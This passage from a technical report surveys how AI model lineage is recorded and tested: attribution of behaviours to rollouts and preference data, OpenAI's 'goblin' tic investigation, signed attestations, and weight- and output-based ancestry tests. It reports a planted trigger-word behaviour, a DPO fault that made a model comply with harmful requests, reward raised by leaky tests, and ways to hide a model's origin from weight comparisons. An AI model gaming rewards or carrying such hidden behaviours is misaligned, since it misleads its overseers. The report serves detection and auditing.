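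The judge needs its own lineage record because developers usually build reward models from language models. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. Both scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

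A judge can also pass on a preference through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen models, the students, write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's own base model, made to prefer one animal by a system prompt or fine-tuning. The student never saw any text from the judge. Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal, in 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair. Two combinations failed a validity check, and in 17 the student's preference moved reliably towards its judge's animal. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared in both combinations they tested.

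The effects were small. A medium-sized effect changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and there was only weak evidence that students named different animals in their answers. Kim and Choi detected no reliable effect when the judge came from the other model family. Those judges' scores also reflected their favourite animals, but the judges favoured different strings, which didn't affect the student in the same way. P2's makers should therefore check whether W shares an ancestor with S, and record any system prompt that W had.

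### Unrolling the loop

The policy is trained on rollouts that it produces. If a PROV graph represents the policy as a single entity, the policy and the rollouts each derive from the other, and PROV's rules about time forbid such a cycle.

The cycle disappears when each version of the policy is a separate entity with its own creation time. Suppose each of the two tuning stages has two rounds. S-mid and P1-mid are the versions halfway through each stage, and the times are when each entity was created.

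| Round | Policy that writes the rollouts | Rollouts | Scores from W | Reference | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S (09:00) | A1 (09:20) | V1 (09:30) | S | S-mid (10:00) |
| 2 | S-mid (10:00) | A2 (10:20) | V2 (10:30) | S | P1 (11:00) |
| 3 | P1 (11:00) | A3 (11:20) | V3 (11:30) | P1 | P1-mid (12:00) |
| 4 | P1-mid (12:00) | A4 (12:20) | V4 (12:30) | P1 | P2 (13:00) |

Every edge now points to something older. Each set of rollouts derives from the policy that generated it and from the prompts. Each set of scores derives from the rollouts and W. Each new policy derives from the previous policy, the rollouts, the scores and the reference.

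The usual record has one edge from P2 to P1 and another from P1 to S. In the unrolled graph, each round connects the new policy to the old one both directly, through the weights, and indirectly, through the rollouts and their scores. Four rounds therefore create 16 routes from S to P2, even without counting the reference model.

The makers can use the longer record to answer questions that they couldn't answer from the single edges. If they find that W malfunctioned only in round 2, they can follow the edges forward from V2 and see that P1 and every later policy are affected, but S-mid is not. If someone later fine-tunes another model on A2, the record already has an entity they can link that model to.

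A real run may have a thousand rounds, so it makes sense to treat all the rollouts from one round as a single collection. But the makers should keep the text itself as well as a hash, because nobody can recover the text from a hash. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) stored every prompt with all eight of the model's answers and a breakdown of each score, in order to trace any suspicious score back to the text that earned it.

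### What deleting one rollout changes

Suppose a model has one parameter, which measures the strength of its tic. In each round, the model writes a rollout with that strength, W rewards it, and the update adds half the rollout's strength to the parameter. If S has a strength of 1, the next four policies have strengths of 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and about 5.06. A record of the run would list four contributions of 0.5, 0.75, 1.125 and about 1.69.

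Subtracting the first contribution from P2's strength gives 4.56. But without the first rollout, the parameter would still have been 1 at the start of round 2, so the later rollouts would all have been weaker and P2's strength would have been 3.375. The first rollout therefore accounts for 1.69 of P2's strength, more than three times its recorded contribution.

With a token for each rollout, an exact expression is possible:

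P2 = (1 + 0.5a₁)(1 + 0.5a₂)(1 + 0.5a₃)(1 + 0.5a₄).

Setting a₁ to 0 gives the correct 3.375. This works only because the toy example has a rule for what the model would have written after a change. A real policy with slightly different weights can pick a different word early on and then write a completely different answer. The record has no token for a text the model never wrote, just as a provenance polynomial has none for a row someone might insert. Sampling is also random, so the makers would have to repeat the altered run several times to find its typical result.

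Deletion can also change how other rollouts in the same round affect training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, has the policy write several answers to each prompt. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 4, the results are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so training discourages the first three and encourages the last. If the makers delete the last answer, the other three have equal scores and no longer affect the weights.

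### Attribution in online reinforcement learning

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define a rollout's influence by the result of deleting it from one update and then repeating the rest of the training, with new rollouts from the altered policy. Their estimate follows the resulting difference in the weights from one update to the next. In simplified form, the rule for later rounds is

new difference = A × (difference before this update) + B × (difference when this round's rollouts were written).

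A represents how a change in the weights alters later updates on the same data (the optimisation effect), and B represents how it alters the data (the sampling effect). In the tic example, A is 1 and B is 0.5. Deleting the first rollout creates a difference of −0.5, which grows by half in each of the next three rounds to −1.69. If B were 0, the difference would stay at −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm, on two simulated robots. They deleted groups of training samples, retrained with fresh rollouts, and measured the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

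| Method | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn, which ignores later updates | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues also proved that it stays small compared with the optimisation effect under certain conditions, including a learning rate that falls over time. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, and they say the sampling effect may not always be small. A correlation of about 0.2 is far below the 0.63 to 0.97 that the best methods reached for fine-tuning language models, although those tests were quite different.

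The estimates were still good enough to improve training. Liu and colleagues repeatedly trained for up to five rounds, removed the samples with the most harmful estimated influence, and retrained on the rest. On six control tasks, they needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average to reach the same performance. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, the method was more than three times as fast as standard training.

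Shu and colleagues filter rollouts within a single training step. They calculate how each rollout would change the weights and discard it if that change points away from the change that good example answers would produce. They tested this on five language models with one to eight billion parameters, using mathematics, physics and everyday-reasoning problems. The filtering gave statistically significant improvements in 36 of 45 settings and did better than discarding rollouts at random. Among rollouts with correct final answers, the discarded ones more often contained flawed reasoning. Comparing weight changes can therefore identify bad training material, but it doesn't estimate how a rollout affects what the model writes later.

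*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution can find the rollouts behind a particular behaviour, which neither of the previous two studies did. Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short fine-tuning stage introduced the link. GRPO then gave some rollouts a bonus if they contained "QZXBT", but only in the first 200 of 1,000 steps. An attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

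In three runs with different random seeds, about 40% of the rollouts the methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking the training steps by the size of their updates, with no information about the behaviour, worked about as well. Updates were larger when scores differed within groups, and the bonus created such differences. Among the early steps that had changed the model, no method did much better than chance.

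Nautiyal then tested whether attribution could separate answers with the planted word from other answers to the same prompt. He had to generate new answers from saved checkpoints because his training logs contained hashes instead of text. The model also assigned higher probability to answers with the planted word, so he adjusted for that. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the main method scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs. When he generated new answers from the second model, the score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, and he could no longer rule out chance. He got more consistent results from the gradient of the planted word alone, but calls this only a lead.

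Retraining gave a much clearer result. In an earlier set of runs with a similar design, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and retrained. The planted response became 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in the three runs, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. P2's makers could use a complete record to choose which rollouts to remove before retraining. They would need several seeds, because the strength of the planted behaviour ranged from 40% to 100% in Nautiyal's main runs despite identical settings.

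### Attribution in fixed preference data

Fixed preference pairs avoid the problem of new rollouts, and some attribution methods work well on them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a fault that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests it had previously refused if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

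Goodfire compared the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) for answers from before and after DPO, and averaged the differences to get a direction that represents the new behaviour. For each training pair, it calculated the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers, and ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the direction. It then changed the data and repeated DPO.

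| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs ranked highest | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four generators | 84% |

The most effective change, removing four of the 20 models from the dataset, was possible only because the dataset identified which model had written each answer. That information didn't show which four to remove, so Goodfire chose those whose answers appeared most often among the highest-ranked pairs. Each ranking method it tried produced a different set of four.

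Blank and colleagues applied the same method to sycophantic agreement, but the behaviour remained even after they removed 60,000 pairs. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect. This resembles the travel query, in which BayTours stayed in the answer when either tour was deleted. If many groups of pairs are each sufficient, removing any one pair changes almost nothing, so attribution by deletion can't identify which pairs caused the behaviour. In this case, knowing the names of the two generators explained the behaviour better than any list of pairs.

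Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found a similar problem in ordinary fine-tuning. They tried to stop a model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Removing the 10% of training documents that attribution methods ranked highest had no effect, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained such wording. Filtering clearly affected only one of the seven behaviours they studied, refusal. They suspect the model had already learned most of the others, and that fine-tuning on almost any chat data brings them out.

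Developers may be able to predict such effects before they train. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a method that predicts which behaviours DPO will amplify and traces the predictions to the data responsible. The predictions had an R² of 0.9 against what the model learned.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's investigation of its models' use of the word "goblin" shows how records and experiments could have complemented each other. The first investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked to include those words. Use of both words had risen, "gremlin" by 52%, but the increase did not seem alarming at the time.

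A larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation, which found the link to the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The prompt explained some of the playfulness but not why the creatures became more common with each model. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts, and the comparison pointed to the Nerdy reward. The table lists the main findings and shows whether a lineage record could have supplied them.

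| Finding | Could a lineage record have supplied it? |
|---|---|
| Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 | No, this needed counts from user traffic |
| The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | No, this needed traffic broken down by setting |
| Training applied the Nerdy reward only with the Nerdy prompt | Yes |
| The reward favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Only the rollouts and scores, which someone then had to compare |
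| Mentions rose at nearly the same rate with and without the Nerdy prompt | Only the checkpoints, whose outputs someone then had to sample |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Only the data and its sources, and someone then had to search the text |
| GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause | Yes, from the dates |

With a good record, OpenAI could have started from a list of the rewards used to train GPT-5.4, but it would still have had to suspect that goblin mentions were a problem before it could test whether those rewards favoured them. The search of the fine-tuning data also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A lineage graph cannot show whether a particular use of a word is a tic.

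The comparison of scores doesn't prove that the reward favoured the word itself. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could easily test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in each output and scoring the output again. P2's makers could do the same with W and the tic, without retraining anything.

OpenAI attributes the spread beyond the Nerdy setting to a feedback loop. The reward makes playful answers more common, and some of these mention goblins, so the policy writes more rollouts with goblins in them. Some rollouts then become fine-tuning data, which makes the model still more likely to mention goblins. An unrolled record would show this as a path from the Nerdy reward to a set of rollouts and then to GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI reports finding creature words in that data but doesn't say which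 models wrote those examples or whether the Nerdy reward had scored them. A record of each example's generator could have shown both.

A personal blog post, *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% under the default one. If these figures are right, the spread that OpenAI saw in training samples had not yet reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations by GPT-5.4.

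GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. That drop shows the effect of users no longer being able to select the Nerdy prompt, but not how the reward had changed the weights, and the habit persisted in GPT-5.5 without that prompt. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that it also banned gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Anyone measuring the habit in Codex therefore needs to know whether that instruction was in place.

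OpenAI claims that the Nerdy reward caused the rise outside the Nerdy setting and that reused rollouts reinforced it. Without a controlled retraining, both causal claims remain inferences. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows how such an experiment can work. Two versions of its GRPO runs used the same model, tasks, computing budget and five seeds, and differed only in the software tests that determined the reward. The weaker tests raised the reward by 8.37 points without any measured change in ability on new problems.

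To separate the possible causes of the goblins, OpenAI could train four versions from one checkpoint, covering each combination of with or without the Nerdy reward and with or without reused rollouts in the fine-tuning data. It has since both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later model with fewer goblins would not show which change had worked.

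## Missing and false records: checking lineage from signatures, weights and outputs

The outside records that P2's makers need for B, T and W may be missing, wrong or deliberately false. Signatures can show that nobody has altered a record since its maker signed it. If there is no record, investigators can test the models themselves for signs that they are related.

### How complete public records are

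Most models on Hugging Face have no stated parent. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, covers all 2,751,212 model repositories that were on the site in March 2026. Of these, 74.2% had no tag linking them to a model family. The share was 54.3% among the most-downloaded 20% of models and above 88% among the least-downloaded 40%.

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,556,240 model records collected on 3 February 2026. They looked for a parent in each model's tags, then in its configuration and model card, and found a valid link for 750,495 models (29.4%). Two years earlier, when the site held about a million models, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that over 60% lacked information about their heritage.

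Some of these models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. A stated parent can also be wrong. According to *TensorDex*, users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the record of the true lineage.

Records of other inputs are also incomplete. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets and licence. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to generate one for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models that had more than 100 downloads in a 2026 snapshot of 2,942,466 models. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7.

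Those scores are generous, because a fifth of the points come from structural fields, such as the format's version number, that were complete for every model. Only 39.35% of the lists named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but just 0.22% had one that went beyond placeholder text. Seven fields about the model, including information about its training, were empty in every list. Some of these gaps may exist because the program failed to extract information that the publishers had provided.

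### What a signed record adds

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that creates attestations as a pipeline runs. In the toy pipeline, it would handle the fine-tuning of B on D1 as follows:

1. It hashes every file that the step reads or writes, including B, D1 and F1.
2. It runs the step in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that isolates its memory and can prove to outsiders which software it loaded.
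3. It puts the hashes and the details of the run into one record, and signs the record with a key generated in that environment.
4. It adds the record to a transparency log, where nobody can change or remove an earlier entry without leaving evidence.

The attestation for the merge includes hashes of the attestations for F1 and F2. A verifier can follow such hashes back from P2, check each signature, and detect whether anyone has since replaced a file such as D1.

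Without trusted hardware, a signature shows only who made a statement. A cloud company that cut a training run short to save money could still sign a record of a completed run. Trusted hardware ties the signing key to the environment that ran the code, so the company would have to defeat the hardware's protections to sign a false record. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly and leave physical attacks out of scope.

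In preliminary tests, the system added less than 8% to training time. The two case studies fine-tuned BERT (an early language model) and a model that ranks search results, so they provide little evidence about the overhead for a large model. The protected environment covered the main processor and its data transfers to the GPU, but not the GPU, which does most of the computation in large training runs.

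An attestation shows that a declared step ran on declared inputs. It doesn't show that the inputs were harmless or that the list of influences is complete. D1 has a valid hash even if every example in it contains the verbal tic. If P2's makers secretly trained B on another dataset before bringing it into the system, the first attestation would list the altered B as an ordinary input. A verifier could catch this by comparing its hash with the publisher's hash for B, but not if the makers presented the altered model as their own base. If the makers bought R from another company, the chain of attestations could stop at R and omit T.

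### Comparing weights

Two models trained from different random starting weights end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Similar weights are therefore good evidence of a shared ancestor, and modelDNA uses this similarity to recover merge recipes.

Someone can hide a model's origin from a simple weight comparison by reordering the units within a layer, which changes the weight matrices but not what the model computes. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested this on fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, and their cosine similarity to their base models fell by more than 0.93.

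Thakur and Khoury's own score does not change when a network's hidden units are reordered. Many networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. For each block, the method multiplies the input and output matrices, which gives a square matrix that does not depend on the order of the units between them. Training gives these square matrices a large component along the identity matrix even in unrelated models, so the method subtracts that component. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 1) has a diagonal average of 2, and subtracting 2 from each diagonal entry leaves rows (1, 1) and (0, −1). The method then compares the remainders by cosine similarity, pairs the blocks that match best, and averages their similarities.

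The method needs both models' weights, and the models must have the same depth and width. It classes two models as related if their score is higher than every score between the reference model and an independently trained model. On 45 pairs of small GPT-2 models, the score separated all 21 related pairs from the 24 unrelated ones. Among public models, two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.99 with the base model. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training than those two, scored 0.336, and seven unrelated models of the same design scored below 0.001.

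The gap between 0.336 and 0.001 is wide, but seven comparison models support only a weak formal guarantee. With n independent models, the method can limit the probability of a false match to 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5% for seven. An attacker could also lower the score. On a small test network, lowering it to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

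*Spanner* compares models of different sizes and designs using the tokens that their vocabularies share. It represents each layer by how that layer relates these tokens to one another, then measures the angle between the spaces that the two models' layers span. The angle is 0 for models that differ only in ways that don't affect their output, and close to a right angle (1.57 radians) for independent models.

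The main test used 83 documented parent-child pairs. With a threshold at which 1% of unrelated pairs from different developers would match by mistake, the method found 98.8% of the true pairs. It missed only Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B and distilling the result. Excluding downloads, comparing 1,000 models of eight billion parameters would cost about $30, cheap enough to check a large part of Hugging Face. The paper doesn't test the method against attackers.

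Spanner can also detect merges. Averages of Qwen3-1.7B and its base version were about 0.14 from each parent. A DARE merge that dropped 90% of the changes was further away, at 0.77 to 0.81, but still well below 1.57. Unlike modelDNA's coefficients, these distances don't show how much each parent contributed.

### Comparing outputs

If a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders have to judge its origins from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and calculate

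μ = (prompts on which both models give the same next token) / (all prompts).

The test excludes prompts such as the start of a famous quotation, which almost any model would continue in the same way. Unrelated models still agree on some of the remaining prompts, so the test also measures how often the suspect model agrees with several control models. Suppose the suspect, P2, agrees with its possible parent, B, on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with two controls on 410 and 380. The test classifies P2 as derived from B only if P2 agrees with B more often than with each control, by a statistically significant margin.

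On two benchmarks with over 600 models of up to four billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the real pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were real. It can miss a model after heavy fine-tuning and wrongly link models that learned from similar data.

The first of these figures depends on what share of the tested pairs are real. Suppose a test finds 85% of true parents and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. If half the pairs are real, 94% of its positive results are correct. But if someone checks P2 against 100 candidates that include one true parent, the test will flag about five unrelated models, and only about 15% of its positive results will be correct.

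Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, address this by testing all the candidates together. They measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's, and check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. They estimate what chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the measured differences among the candidates. If the closest candidate passes, they move it to the result set and test the rest again, until no remaining candidate passes.

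The method returns a set of models that, as the number of prompts grows, provably contains every true ancestor in the pool with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The benchmark had 455 models of up to three billion parameters. When a pool of 50 contained two true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases and returned 2.1 models on average. Each test used 100,000 prompts, although fewer were often enough.

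The guarantee covers only ancestors in the pool, so it doesn't cover B if the pool omits it. A separate theorem shows that the method will probably exclude all unrelated models, but only if every true ancestor behaves more like the suspect than any unrelated model does. The method allows for several ancestors, as in a merge, but every benchmark case with two ancestors was a chain of a parent and a grandparent.

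These tests also assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade them. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for an investigator who has the source model's token probabilities but only text from the suspect. It similarly assumes that the suspect's provider may know the general method but not the particular prompts.

### Finding out which model came first

The distance between B and P2 is the same in both directions, so a close match doesn't show which model is the parent. A dishonest company could use the same match to claim that B derives from P2.

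Horwitz and colleagues' method, MoTHer, uses weights to infer which of two related models is the parent. It measures the kurtosis of each weight matrix, which is high if a few values lie far from the rest. The values −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3 have a kurtosis of 3. In the models they studied, kurtosis rose during broad, general training and fell during specialised fine-tuning. If two closely related models are both fine-tuned, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. The user has to know which kind of training each model went through, because general training reverses the rule.

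MoTHer measures the distance between models' weights to decide which models to link. In a family tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models. The method then finds the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that seem to point the wrong way.

MoTHer's tree cannot represent merges, and including a merged model can replace correct links with wrong ones. In the toy example, the plain average M = (2, 3) is 2.24 from each of B, F1 and F2, while F2 is 4 from B. The shortest tree therefore links F2 to M instead of to B. MoTHer also works only within one architecture and requires the weights of every model in the collection.

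*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes TRACE-Edge, which infers lineage from the probabilities models assign to given text, without needing their weights. It also needs sample data for each task used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's examples, and the model's children tend to inherit the increase. A child should therefore differ from its parent by a gain on exactly one task.

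For each possible parent and child, the method calculates the average change in log-likelihood on each task. The score is

largest change − max(second-largest change, size of the most negative change).

Suppose training a base model on mathematics produces model G, and training G on translation produces model C. The changes below are invented.

| Proposed parent and child | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries | Score |
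|---|---|---|---|---|
| G and C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Base and C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C and G | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The true pair scores highest, and reversing it gives a negative score. TRACE-Edge then selects the tree with the highest total.

The tests used 25 trees of seven or nine models. With examples from the training data, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74% of models, compared with 62% for a method based on output similarity. Guessing would be right about one time in six for the smaller trees. With new examples of the same tasks, TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell to 55.8%, compared with 50.7% for the output-similarity method. Both methods were given the true base model. TRACE-Edge also assumes that investigators know all the tasks and have every model in the tree. If the weights are available, they are far better evidence of which models are linked, because weight distance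 recovered every link in these trees, though not its direction.

### When weights and behaviour disagree

*Spanner* also compares its weight distances with distances from PhyloLM, which measures how similar models' sampled answers are. The numbers below are median distances, so lower means more similar. The two methods use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Relationship | Weights | Outputs |
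|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and parent | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merge and parent | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Parent and child after long further pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Distilled student and teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Independent models, same developer | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Independent models, different developers | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Extensive further training removes most of the similarity between a model's weights and its parent's, although the two models still behave alike. Independently trained models from one developer have unrelated weights but give similar answers, perhaps because the developer reuses data and training methods. An investigator who had only the answers might wrongly conclude that one of these models was derived from the other.

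Distilled students were no closer to their teachers than independent models from the same developer were to each other. Before distillation, the students' base models had been slightly closer to the teachers, at 0.796. There were only seven such cases and the results varied widely, but similar output alone is weak evidence of distillation.

Weight comparisons give clearer results for distilled models, but they test only whether the student inherited weights. Thakur and Khoury distilled GPT-2 models into students with fresh starting weights, and the students' similarity scores with their teachers were about 0.002, as low as those of independent models. That result is correct, because the students inherited no weights. In the toy pipeline, the same test would link S to M but not to T, unless T and M share an ancestor.

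The table summarises what each method can detect.

| Method | Access needed | Fine-tuning | Merges | Distillation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights, same depth and width | Yes | Partly, with a lower score | No | No |
| Spanner | Weights | Yes | Yes, but not each parent's share | No | No |
| Horwitz and colleagues (MoTHer) | Weights of the whole collection, same architecture | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the kind of training is known |
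| Nikolić and colleagues | Text from the suspect, candidates and controls | Yes | Not tested separately | May mistake it for weight descent | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | Text from the suspect and all candidates | Yes | Allowed for, but tested only on chains | May mistake it for weight descent | No |
| TRACE-Edge | Token probabilities and examples of each task | Yes | No | Not covered | Yes, if the tasks and base model are known |

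### Declared and inferred links

A test can contradict a stated parent. *Spanner* checks 101 parents that uploaders had named on Hugging Face. Two of the models appeared unrelated to their stated parents, and several others were related but closer to another model. For instance, eight models whose uploaders named Qwen3-1.7B as the parent were at a distance of 0.287 from it, but only 0.003 to 0.004 from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The uploaders may have named the wrong version, and the paper does not call these listings false.

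Errors in declared links also affect the tests' measured accuracy, because many benchmarks use those links as ground truth. Spanner missed one pair labelled as related in another group's benchmark, but the label seems to have been wrong, since the child's model card lists a different parent.

Some false claims are deliberate. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a company that seeks credit for someone else's model by presenting a close relative, such as that model's grandparent, as its parent. Their method builds an extra model from the difference between the supposed parent's and child's weights. It then checks whether the parent's responses, represented as vectors, match the combined responses of the child and the extra model. They prove that this match is necessary for descent, so failing the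 test is evidence against a claim, but passing it doesn't prove the claim.

A provenance record should keep the results of such tests separate from declared links. If an auditor finds that P2 and B have similar weights, adding a wasDerivedFrom edge from P2 to B would assert a direction the test can't establish. The auditor can instead record the comparison as an activity and its result as an entity. The distance here is invented:

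```
activity(compare1)
used(c1; compare1, P2, -)
used(c2; compare1, B, -)
entity(result1, [ex:finding="shared weight ancestry",
  ex:method="Spanner", ex:distance="0.14"])
wasGeneratedBy(c3; result1, compare1, -)
wasAttributedTo(result1, auditor)
```

The result should also include the threshold, the control models, the method's error rate on a named benchmark and the list of candidates. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether B was the best match among 100 models or the only one tested. If the makers declared a different parent, their statement stays in its own bundle, so both claims remain visible.

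CodeLlama's score of 0.336 was strong evidence that it descended from Llama 2 because unrelated models scored so much lower, but it doesn't mean that the probability of descent was 34%. If an auditor can estimate the probability that each inferred link is real, provenance polynomials help to combine these probabilities. Suppose P2 connects to a possible ancestor through link e1, followed by either e2 or e3. The expression is e1·e2 + e1·e3, the same form as the one for BayTours. If each link has an independent 90% chance of being real, the connection has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Putting the probabilities straight into the expression would give an impossible 162%, so it is safer to store the expression and calculate the probability at the end. The errors may not be independent, though, because one test can misjudge several related models for the same reason.

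Labelling inferred metadata is just as important. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that over half lacked a licence or a label for how they were derived. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from repository tags and the names of settings in configuration files, which raised the number of traceable chains of derivation methods from 31,795 to 131,788. About three quarters of the chains in the completed data therefore depend on predicted labels, and the classifiers always output a prediction, even for models with no known relatives. Someone checking whether P2 may legally be sold needs to be able to exclude those predictions.

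## Which behavioural questions lineage records can answer

P2's makers now have a lineage record, partly declared and partly inferred from tests, but they still want to know where the verbal tic came from. If an edge in the record means only that a step used a file, they can follow the edges to list possible sources. They can use the same graph to make claims about causes if they can also rerun each step with a changed input.

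### Reading a provenance graph as a causal model

Cheney treats a provenance graph as a structural causal model, in which every variable except the inputs has a function that computes it from its parents. This allows interventions, which set a variable to a chosen value regardless of its parents and recompute the variables that depend on it.

A calculation has two steps, Y = X + 1 and Z = Y × 2. A run that starts with X = 3 gives Y = 4 and Z = 8. Here are three possible records of that run and the values of Z they predict after a change.

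| Record | Type of approximation | Z after setting Y to 10 | Z after starting with X = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 4, Z = 8 | Pointwise | 8 (wrong) | 8 (wrong) |
| Y = 4, Z = Y × 2 | Local | 20 (right) | 8 (wrong) |
| Y = X + 1, Z = Y × 2 | Global | 20 (right) | 12 (right) |

Cheney's weakest requirement on a record is pointwise approximation, which means the record reproduces the original run. The strongest is global approximation, which means it gives the right values after any change. Local approximation lies between them and means the record gives the right values for the original run even if someone holds an intermediate value fixed.

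For P2, a folder containing every checkpoint is only a pointwise record. A local record also needs a way to rerun each step that follows a value the makers might change. The makers can have a local record even if they have lost access to the teacher T. T and its prompts are inputs, which stay fixed, so a stored copy of the answers R can replace the step that produced them. The makers can't have a global record, because without T nobody could find out what it would have written for other prompts. Stored rollouts can't replace the step that produced them, because changing S changes the rollouts.

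Cheney then considers which earlier values caused a result, using Halpern and Pearl's definition of "actual cause". Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and, under some setting of the other variables, the outcome depends on the event. The outcome must also still occur under that setting if the event does. The travel query shows why the definition involves other variables. BayTours has two boat tours, and deleting either one alone doesn't change the query's answer. But if the second tour were missing, BayTours would stay in the answer with the first tour and disappear without it. The first tour is therefore an actual cause, and the second is too by the same argument.

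Following every edge back from a result finds all its actual causes, but also finds values that did not cause it. Model N, which copied only the parameter that training on D1 had left unchanged, has a path back to D1 although D1 made no difference to it. No simple graph search can fix this in general. Cheney cites a proof by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that identifying actual causes is NP-hard, even if every variable is either true or false. There is no known polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, whereas following edges is always fast. Cheney left some of his claims about the causal meaning of individual edges as conjectures.

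A pipeline with seven steps has a manageable number of combinations, but evaluating them takes a lot of processing because computing one function may mean training a model.

A backward search is guaranteed to miss no cause only if the graph contains every real dependency and each step has a known function. A training step's function is known only in the sense that its owner can run the step, with the random seed counted as an input. The tic must also be in the graph, and the makers can include it by adding a final step that takes P2 and a fixed set of prompts and returns the share of answers containing the tic.

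### Could D2 have contributed?

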